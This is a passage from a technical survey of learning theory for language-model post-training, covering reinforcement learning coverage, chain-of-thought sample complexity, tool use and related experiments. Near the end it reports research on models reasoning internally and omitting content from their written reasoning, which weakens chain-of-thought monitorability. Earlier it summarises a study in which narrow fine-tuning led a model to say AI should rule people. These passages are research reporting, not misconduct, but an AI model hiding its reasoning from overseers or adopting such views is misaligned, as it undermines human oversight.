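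### What one pass of gradient descent achieves

A language model usually sees its training data only once, so it does not reach the highest possible likelihood on that data. For the linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of plain gradient descent improves coverage, but that in the worst case the number of steps must grow in proportion to response length. Some prompts produce gradients that grow with response length, which requires a lower learning rate, and the model then learns too slowly from other prompts.

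Dividing each batch's gradient by the gradient's magnitude removes this dependence on length if the batches are large enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that Adam may have a similar advantage because it also rescales gradients, but they have not proved this.

### What the coverage theorems assume

The most important assumption is that the training data already cover the task. If the data distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time and the model covers that distribution, the model will also find correct responses. The theorem does not explain where a correct response comes from when the data rarely contain one, as with the new proofs in mathematics.

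The other assumptions are also strong. They are that prompts come from the same distribution in pre-training and post-training, that examples are i.i.d. and divide neatly into prompts and responses, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues relax the last assumption in some results. Their definition compares probabilities of complete responses, but many chains of thought can lead to the same answer, so a model could cover the answers well even if it covers the individual chains badly.

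Nobody can measure the coverage profile of a real model directly, because the true probability of a response is unknown. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, with a large k. The theorem that coverage is necessary concerns best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues note that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unknown.

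### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In GRPO, a common algorithm, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the update depends on how each answer's reward differs from the group's average. If every answer fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight, this happens more than 99% of the time. Coverage therefore matters here too, but the model producing the answers changes during training.

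Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the usual reinforcement learning only makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

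A model can improve its average this way while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves two problems in 5% of attempts each, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

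Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores when k is large. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is much less of a concern for code because a program has to pass all its unit tests.

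The main reply is that these training runs were too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a project called ProRL found that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

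Newer experiments also find that the curves cross, but they make the crossing harder to interpret. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3 models on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also built a hybrid that samples from the base model but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ. In the 4-billion-weight model, they differ at about 4% of positions.

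| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| 4 billion, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| 8 billion weights, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| 8 billion, after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| 8 billion, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

The hybrid keeps most of the gain in pass@1 and more of the base model's variety, so a trained model can have learned useful choices even if its own pass@256 has not improved. These choices depend on context. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. The hybrid runs both models at every step, and its lead over the smaller base model at k = 256 could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also caution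 that no finite number of attempts identifies everything a model can produce.

Part of the dispute over whether post-training creates new abilities is about what "new" means. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, unless the sampling rule excludes it, so an ability can be new only in the sense that the model was previously unlikely to succeed within a given number of attempts. By that standard, making existing steps more reliable can create a new ability. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds in about 36% of attempts.

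### How training can lose the best answers

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that good coverage at the start does not guarantee efficient learning. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. The following example, with one prompt and a separate weight for each answer, shows how it can go wrong:

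| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Good | 0.9 | 4/6 |
| Useless | 0 | 1/6 |

A small gradient step raises the average reward but slightly lowers the probability of the best answer. The update to each answer's weight is proportional to how often the model gives that answer, so the common good answer gains more than the rare best one. In this example the drop is small and temporary, but Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six, and the probability of a best answer then becomes exponentially small before training recovers. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling more answers per step would not help.

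Developers often penalise KL divergence from the base model to keep the trained model close to it. The penalty does not prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak for the model to improve much. This fits an experiment by Yue and colleagues, in which a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose penalising distance from a recent version of the model and updating that version regularly. A strong penalty then keeps each stage of training close to its starting point, while the model can still move far from the base over many stages. For models with fixed features and a linear output layer, they prove that the total number of samples and steps depends on the base model's coverage. ProRL used such updates, so they may have contributed to its results, along with the longer training.

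### New combinations of known skills

Yuan and colleagues argued more directly that reinforcement learning can teach something new. As Qu recounts, they first taught a model individual functions such as f and g, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to compute f(g(x)). The model learned to combine functions and carried this over to new settings. But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment. A model that could solve the separate sub-problems did not improve with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them unless it had already imitated solutions to chains of two.

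Coverage, meaning whether a model ever produces a complete solution, could reconcile these findings. Qu distinguishes this from whether the model can carry out each step. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning failed when complete solutions never appeared in training, even if the model performed each step reliably. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps was enough for reinforcement learning to begin working. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the same point on a single AIME problem. With reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight model first shown the correct derivation reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

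Once a model finds some combinations of skills, it can generalise to others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, it passed all tests on 60–70% of problems with certain unseen combinations of skills, compared with almost none before. Its score stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%.

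The structure of a combination also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of operations. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and generalised to tree shapes they had not seen in training. A theory based only on the number of steps would not explain this difference.

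These experiments support a limited form of the claim that reinforcement learning adds abilities. It can help a model find new combinations of skills when the model already finds related ones, but there is little evidence that it can teach a missing skill from rewards alone. The experiments all used far smaller models than the one that produced the new mathematical proofs. Settling the question for that model would require knowing how often it solved the same problems before reinforcement learning.

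### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Imitation can teach a model solutions that it would almost never find by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model trained on a stronger model's chains of thought had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, needed only a few such examples. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base model, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

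Reinforcement learning may carry over to changed conditions better than imitation does. In 2025, Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the navigation task, the training instructions used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from about 81% to 92%, while imitation reduced it to about 1%. A drop this large suggests that the model trained by imitation had become tied to one set of commands, though it may not have forgotten how to navigate. Chu and colleagues also found imitation useful for teaching the answer format before reinforcement learning.

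If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a REINFORCE step is the same as an imitation step on the correct answers the model has just sampled, apart from a scaling factor. Rejection fine-tuning samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* cites evidence that such methods can compete with reinforcement learning. A fair test of whether the objective matters would therefore have to use the same source of answers for imitation and reinforcement learning. Someone else's solutions may contain steps to which the model assigns very low probability, and fitting them may change its weights much more than reinforcing its own solutions would.

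The order of training also matters. Qu describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which imitation followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the model on fewer solutions, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained model improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts. A theorem about either method would have to specify the model's state when that method is first applied.

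### Broad effects of narrow training

Post-training can also change behaviour that its examples never mention. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without disclosing it. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For instance, it recommended harmful acts or said that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers. The highest rate for any model they tested was about 50%.

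In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the change, and the apparent intention behind it mattered.

Classical guarantees cover only new requests for code, so they would not have predicted this result. The examples fit the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user" equally well, which is another case of non-identifiability. If pre-training makes a generally malicious assistant ten times as probable as one that is malicious only in code, in a Bayesian account it is still ten times as probable after 6,000 examples. To predict the result, a theory would have needed these odds in advance. It would also have needed a way to calculate how the user's stated purpose changes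 them and how closely training by gradient descent matches them.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) built a small theory of this kind for agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, and trained some agents to reach a second object afterwards. They then let each agent choose between other pairs of objects, 276 in all. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences.

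Their model predicts such choices from an agent's training history alone. It describes the agent by a few numbers, assumes a simple rule for how they determine its choices, and simulates how reward would change the numbers at each stage. It predicted the preferences well, even for kinds of training history that Brown and Young had not used to fit it. But it needed data from other trained agents to determine which features are prominent and which ones agents confuse. For a language model, the corresponding features might include honesty, carelessness and hostility, and nobody has a complete list of them or a way to measure their prominence before fine-tuning begins.

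## What a theory must say about chains of thought

Reinforcement learning works best when a model can already write a complete solution sometimes. For a hard problem, that solution may run to thousands of tokens, and one wrong token can spoil it. A theory therefore has to determine whether learning to write long chains takes more data than learning to write short ones. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) made this question mathematically precise, and work published in 2026 has largely answered it.

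### Learning from answers or from whole chains

In their model, a generator is a fixed rule that gives one next token for every finite string. Starting from a prompt, applying the rule and appending the resulting token T times produces a chain of T new tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner knows a class of generators that contains the correct one. It receives prompts drawn i.i.d. from some distribution, either all with only their final answers or all with their whole chains. In both cases, the test is to predict the final answer for a fresh prompt.

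A small class from Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, shows how much the choice can matter. The only tokens are 0 and 1, and each generator has its own endless sequence of them. If the text so far is the beginning of that sequence, the generator writes the sequence's next symbol. Otherwise it writes 0. For the sequence 000101… and T = 3, three prompts give these results:

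| Prompt | Whole chain | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth symbols of the sequence, and these symbols could be anything. A learner who sees only the answers to two of the prompts knows nothing about the third answer, but the whole chain for 000 reveals all three.

The difference grows with T. Suppose T is 1,000, the learner knows that the sequence starts with 1,000 zeros, and coin flips determined the next 1,000 symbols. The prompts are strings of 1 to 1,000 zeros, all equally likely. After seeing 99 final answers, the learner must guess on about 90% of prompts, so its error is about 45%. After seeing 99 whole chains, it must guess only on prompts longer than the longest it has seen. These make up about 1% of prompts on average, so its error is about 0.5%.

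The class of generators has VC dimension 1. Two strings can both be followed by a 1 only if both begin the same sequence, and then the longer string already contains the symbol that follows the shorter one. But the class of final answers has VC dimension T, because the answers to T prompts can be any combination of 0s and 1s.

### How the number of examples grows with length

If each generator has a short description, the length of the chain hardly affects the error bound, even when the training data contain only final answers. A k-bit rule for the next token is also a k-bit rule for the answer after T steps, so the earlier description-length bound applies. With 10,000 bits and a million examples, at most about 0.7% of final answers are wrong, whether the chain has ten tokens or ten thousand. Unlike the earlier error of 0.7% per token, this error does not build up over a long solution, because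 each example is a whole problem.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, for a possibly infinite class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d · T when the training data contains only final answers, and d · log T when it contains whole chains. They count the ways the generators can behave on m training prompts, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count. Sauer's lemma, a standard result, limits a class of VC dimension d to about (em/d)^d ways of labelling m inputs.

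When the training data include whole chains, a generator's behaviour on them depends only on its choices at the m · T points where the chains add a token. If the data include only final answers, the strings in between are unknown. About 2^T of them are possible for each prompt, so the count has to cover m · 2^T inputs. The number of prompts, m, is therefore multiplied by T with whole chains and by 2^T with final answers. For T = 1,000, the base-2 logarithms of these factors are about 10 and 1,000.

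These results depend on using the same generator at every step, as a language model does when it reuses its weights. If each step could have its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T, even when training on whole chains.

Learning from whole chains can also take far less computation than learning from final answers. When a generator produces each bit by comparing a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold, every step of a chain is an ordinary training example, and linear programming finds suitable weights quickly. Joshi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn this class from final answers in polynomial time, under a hardness assumption that follows from the security of RSA encryption. This is because repeated thresholds can imitate circuits that are thought to be infeasible to learn from their outputs.

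They also construct a class of generators that can run any program by looking up earlier positions, much as attention does. The number of examples needed to learn a program depends mainly on its length, even if it runs for a very long time. But learning it in a reasonable time requires examples whose chains of thought record every step of the computation.

### Removing the dependence on length

In April 2026 Hanneke and colleagues proved that the logarithm is unnecessary when the learner trains on whole chains. Their learner compresses its training data by selecting a few chains that are enough to rebuild its predictor, which must then reproduce all the others. If 50 of 10,000 chains are enough, the other 9,950 serve as a test that the predictor has passed.

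The method splits each chain of T tokens into T next-token examples, fits several generators to examples from a few chains each, and takes a majority vote. The bound depends on the number of chains selected, not on the number of tokens in them. But it also includes a factor for the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after inputs and predictors swap roles. If the VC dimension d is 10, the dual could be as high as 2,048.

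In July, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this factor too. With a vocabulary of two tokens, learning to write whole chains takes only about d examples, the same as learning to predict one token, apart from the usual factors for accuracy and confidence. This holds even if the length varies from prompt to prompt. Li's proof uses a new measure of complexity that, unlike the usual measure for problems with many possible labels, cannot increase when a rule runs repeatedly. The learner is impractical because for every new prompt it must build a graph of all the chains that the class could produce on that prompt and the training prompts.

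A much simpler method achieves the same rate. Bagging, an old machine-learning technique, trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their outputs by vote. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) has the generators vote on every token. For chains of T tokens and a permitted chance of failure δ, the method needs log₂(2T/δ) generators, rounded up. With a million tokens and δ = 0.01, that is 28 generators.

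Suppose 28 generators each make one mistake in a chain, all at different steps. Each would write a wrong chain alone, but a majority vote at each step gives a correct one. For each prompt, the proof bounds the error at the step where a randomly trained generator is most likely to fail. This is an ordinary one-step problem, because every generator has learned to be right at that step in its own training chains. If most generators are right at this worst step, the vote is right at every step.

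| Result | Learner | Whole chains needed, for two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Any generator that reproduces the training chains | d · log T |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Vote built from a few selected chains | d times the dual VC dimension |
| Li | Graph of all possible chains | d |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Vote of about log T generators | d |

Li also proves that the logarithm in the top row is sometimes unavoidable for a single generator chosen only because it fits the training data. A trained language model is a single generator, so this worst case might apply to it. The effect would be small, because going from a thousand to a million tokens only doubles the logarithm.

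### What final answers alone can teach

The VC dimension of the final answers grows with chain length T at different rates for different classes. Hanneke and colleagues prove that almost any rate between constant and proportional to T occurs for some class. They start from the sequences in the example and allow 1s only at certain positions, whose spacing determines the rate. If those are the square positions (1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on), counted from some starting point, then at most √T of any T consecutive positions can hold a 1. The VC dimension is therefore 10 for chains of 100 tokens and 100 for chains of 10,000.

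No number like the VC dimension can both be finite exactly when growth is slower than proportional to T and limit how fast that growth can be. If such a number existed, each finite value would set a ceiling on growth. But one can construct a rate that eventually exceeds every one of these ceilings and is still slower than proportional to T. Some class grows at this rate, so its value would have to be finite, yet every finite value would set too low a ceiling. Theorists can therefore find sufficient conditions for slow growth, but not a complete test of this kind.

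*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops the assumption that prompts are i.i.d. An adversary picks them one at a time, and the learner is judged by how many mistakes it makes. The Littlestone dimension of a class of generators is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best next-token learner. If the learner sees the whole chain after each answer, this number also bounds its mistakes on chains of any length, because the text before the first wrong token is correct and so each wrong chain reveals one ordinary next-token mistake. If the learner sees only the final answer, the bound can grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, and every growth rate between constant and logarithmic occurs.

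This guarantee would still hold if the kind of prompt changed, unlike those of the i.i.d. theorems. But it requires feedback after every prompt, and the Littlestone dimension can be infinite even for simple classes, such as thresholds on a line. Seeing whole chains also doesn't always help much. For the weighted sums of d bits, the number of mistakes is proportional to d² with either kind of feedback.

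### When an early mistake spreads

A chain of thought can also let a model solve problems outside its training distribution. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on additions, products of single digits and multiplication by ten. The model can still find 7 · 26, which is a new kind of problem, by using only the kinds of steps it was trained on: 7 · 2 = 14, 10 · 14 = 140, 7 · 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

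The disadvantage is that later questions depend on earlier answers. If the model outputs 15 for 7 · 2 and makes no other mistake, it ends with 150 + 42 = 192, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10. Zhang and colleagues show that the total risk is at most the model's error on the last question when all earlier steps are right, plus the change in its last answer caused by its own earlier mistakes.

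The size of the second part depends on how sensitive each step is. Suppose the model's answers are off by at most η, and changing a question by one unit changes the model's answer by at most φ units. Suppose also that each new question changes by no more than the largest change in the earlier questions and answers. In a chain of K questions, the last question can then be off by up to

η · (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(K−2)).

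For 21 questions, this is 2η if φ = 0.5, 20η if φ = 1, and about 6,600η if φ = 1.5. Without a limit on sensitivity, a model can be almost exactly right on every possible question and still reach the worst possible answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible under these conditions, but the conditions suit numbers better than text. Mathematical statements are as much of a problem here as for the earlier bound on shifted tasks, because φ would be very large and the bound would allow errors to grow very rapidly. Yet models complete very long proofs, probably in part because they check their work. When a check restores the right value, the slip no longer affects later steps, but a bound that uses the same φ for every step does not reflect the benefit of occasional checks.

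### How many steps to take

A longer chain is not always better. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a model simple enough that one can calculate when extra steps help. The prompt contains examples of a linear function with D unknown weights. A single attention layer learns from many training tasks how to improve an estimate of these weights in one step. At test time it starts with an estimate of zero and repeats the step, adding each new estimate to the prompt.

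With only one unknown weight, each step would multiply the remaining error by a fixed factor. A factor of 0.5 leaves a thousandth of the error after ten steps, whereas a factor of −1.1 makes it 2.6 times as large. With many weights, the error can shrink in some directions and grow in others, so the total can fall at first and then rise.

When D is large, the outcome depends on the number of examples per unknown weight and the number of training tasks per unknown weight. For training data without noise, their formulas give these results, with a starting error of 1:

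| Examples per weight | Training tasks per weight | Tasks per weight needed for stability | Error after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.6 | Falls exponentially to zero |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Falls slowly, as one over the square root of the number of steps |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Settles at 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 38 | Eventually grows without limit |

In the third row, the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the weights, and further thinking cannot supply it. In the last row, the prompt contains enough information, but the learned step is too inaccurate to repeat many times, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. The last two rows show that more examples can make long chains worse. Just below the stability threshold, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the shortfall in training tasks.

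The derivation relies on a mathematical condition that was checked numerically but not proved. In experiments with 50 unknown weights, fully trained attention layers showed the same kinds of behaviour, although the error fell more gradually with the standard form of attention. The model in the derivation repeats one update, whereas a language model working on a proof can change its method or abandon an approach. The calculation still identifies two reasons why extra tokens may stop helping, one remedied by more information in the prompt and the other by better training.

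### How well the assumptions fit real training

The sample-complexity theorems assume that some generator in a class of finite VC dimension produced all the training chains. This assumption is formally easy to satisfy, because a network with a fixed number of finite-precision weights belongs to a finite class. But for 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, Joshi and colleagues' bound for finite classes requires about 1.6 trillion examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. A useful guarantee would need a much smaller class, so a theory would still have to explain why training finds compressible networks.

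Human text does not come from one deterministic generator. It also often contains more than the final answer but less than the whole chain. A published proof, for example, includes many intermediate steps but usually omits the failed attempts that led to it. The formal model does not cover chains that are incomplete in this way or that contain mistakes.

Another assumption is that each prompt has a single right answer, although a theorem can have many valid proofs. Hanneke and colleagues suggest a loss that accepts all valid proofs for future work, but their methods rely on the single-answer assumption and do not carry over directly. Hanneke and colleagues also show why the class must be restricted. One class with infinite VC dimension has final answers that are trivial to learn for every even T but impossible to learn for every odd T, even from whole chains.

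In the i.i.d. theorems, test prompts also come from the training distribution, and the stopping rule is the same in training and testing. The theorems therefore show how much data long chains require, but not whether a model trained on short chains can write longer ones. The theorems about transformers and counting programs are more relevant to this second problem, length generalisation.

Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data, rewards for chains that the model wrote itself. For a yes/no question, the reward reveals the right answer, so it gives the same information as training on final answers. For a proof, a rejection reveals only that this attempt failed. A rewarded chain can also contain wrong steps that happened to lead to a correct answer. The hardness theorem suggests that learning from such rewards could be hopeless in general, but it concerns a learner that starts with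 no knowledge of the chains. A pre-trained model already gives some correct chains a reasonable probability, and a theorem about reinforcement learning would have to combine that coverage with the structure of the generator.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that more reinforcement learning could make chains of thought less like the human writing that models first trained on. Even a reward that does not depend on the chain can change it, because the same weights produce both the chain and the answer.

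### Reasoning that is not written down

Models also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of new models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

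Pre-training seems to be an important cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity (equivalently, lower cross-entropy loss) after pre-training reason better without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs its layers several times for each token, so it can carry out more sequential steps before it writes anything.

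A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it would normally write. In the institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The institute tested models under explicit instructions, so its result does not show how often they omit steps in ordinary use.

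All of this is consistent with the theorems, which allow the generator to do any amount of computation before each token. But it makes whole chains less informative than the small example suggests. If a model works out 7 · 26 internally and writes only 182, its whole chain is the final answer. A student model that imitates a stronger one may have to learn steps that never appear in the text.

The number of tokens a model writes is a poor measure of how much reasoning it has done, because a model can also calculate internally. Achille and Soatto's account of speed on new problems measures time by the length of the chain of thought. If one model writes a hundred tokens for a calculation that another does internally before writing any, the second looks far faster on this measure, even if both perform the same number of operations.

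## What a theory must say about tools and about what the model is shown

A model can also leave part of a calculation to a program. If it writes 7 * 26 as a call to a Python interpreter, the surrounding program runs the call and adds 182 to the text. The theorems about chains of thought assume that one generator writes every token after the prompt, so they do not cover this case.

### What a tool call changes

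Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, divide an agent's text into thoughts, commands to a tool, observations that the tool returns, and outputs that make up the answer. The probability of a complete run is then a product of two kinds of factor:

p(run) = ∏ q(model's token | text before it) · ∏ T(observation | command, state of the world).

Training can change q but not T. Malach and colleagues leave the observations out of the training loss, because the tool will supply them when the model is in use.

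The second factor changes the learning problem. What the model writes now affects what it reads next, so its inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution, even if the users' prompts do. Some steps become exact, since an interpreter makes no arithmetic mistakes. The text can also gain facts that are in neither the prompt nor the weights.

### Solutions that come within reach

Yue and colleagues argued that the usual reinforcement learning on text only makes solutions more likely that the base model can already produce. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool can add new ones. In their proof, solving a problem requires the value of a function that returns an unpredictable string of m bits for each input. A model that can call the function gets the string for certain, while a model without the tool has to guess it. If p is the probability of a solution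 with the tool and q the probability without it, then

q(solution) = p(solution) · 2^(−m).

For m = 256, a model that succeeds in half its attempts with the tool would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts without it.

The unpredictable function is an idealisation of cryptographic functions such as SHA-256. Real cryptographic functions are short programs that a model could work through in writing, so Lin and Xu prove another result, which counts tokens. They call a strategy feasible within B tokens if the model can produce a text of at most that length that carries it out. A loop that checks ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens in Python, while writing out the checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million. For any token limit, there is a problem size at which the written checks exceed the limit but the program still fits. A model that does several checks internally before each token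 can handle larger problems, but the number of tokens it needs still grows with the number of cases.

To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to use a Python interpreter and compared it with the text-only Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | pass@1 with tool | pass@1 text only | pass@256 with tool | pass@256 text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
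| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

These curves do not cross, unlike those that Yue and colleagues measured. The Omni-MATH result is stronger evidence than the AIME results, where the differences at 256 attempts amount to only two or three problems. On Omni-MATH, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with the tool and 1.8% only without it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool, because only one of the two models had received the extra training. But reinforcement learning on text alone tends to lower pass@256, so the extra training by itself is unlikely to explain the gain.

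The advantage was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm. It was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on the problems that another language model graded as least suitable. In one solution, the model turned a geometry problem about polygons into an equation, then wrote a program that tested the equation for all 10,000 combinations of side counts. In another, it used code to look for counterexamples to a guess before trying to prove it. The model therefore uses the tool for more than arithmetic, but the theorems don't explain how a model learns when to use it.

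### Limited memory and external storage

The benefit of repeated tool calls is clearest in state-space models, because their memory has a fixed size. With B bits of memory, such a model can be in at most 2^B states when it finishes reading a problem. Without further input, its answer depends only on that state and on chance. Two n-digit numbers have more than 10^n possible sums, so 10,000 bits are too few to distinguish them all once n exceeds about 3,010, however long the chain of thought. Malach and colleagues prove a general version of this for any task in which the number of likely answers grows without limit. A single tool call does not help, because the same argument applies to the state after the result arrives.

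Unlimited calls remove the restriction. The proof uses a tool that moves a pointer along an external memory and reads or writes one symbol at a time. This lets a model imitate a Turing machine, a finite table that lists, for each internal state and symbol under the pointer, what to write, where to move and which state comes next. The training examples record complete runs of a machine that solves the task, and the learner looks up each state and symbol in those records. Once the training problems are complex enough to contain nearly all the state-symbol pairs that matter, the learner also succeeds on much longer problems, and this holds for every problem a computer can solve.

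The guarantee is less impressive than it sounds, because the training data spell out the algorithm and the learner only matches strings. The experiments used ordinary gradient descent, but in most of them the models were also trained on ready-made algorithms. After training on additions of numbers with up to five digits, Mamba, a state-space model, added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while a transformer trained the same way failed on longer numbers. After training on multiplying numbers of up to ten digits by a one-digit number, Mamba again handled 1,000 digits without error, and Pythia, a transformer, got 79% right at 20 digits. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle was harder, since the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of discs. The best of ten Mamba runs, trained on up to eight discs, solved 49% of puzzles with twelve.

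Malach and colleagues also trained transformer and Mamba models to repair a fault in programs of up to 16 files. Some of the runs the models learned from came from a real coding agent instead of a fixed procedure. The transformer did better on small programs. Mamba did better on programs larger than any in training, but only when it had learned from agents that ran the code repeatedly. It failed on large programs when it had learned to read everything once and then write all the changes. The result does not prove that transformers are unsuited to such work, because they had to read texts longer than their training context, and the earlier experiments on addition showed that a better format can let them extrapolate too.

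### Information missing from the prompt

Sometimes the prompt does not determine the answer, and more computation on it will not help. *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) analyses this with a simple model in which the text depends on a hidden state that can take two values. Even a perfect predictor of the text has to average over the two values, and if the text so far fits the wrong one better, it will be confident and wrong. Corielli calls the extra uncertainty from not knowing the state a sufficiency gap, and distinguishes it from errors that further training could remove.

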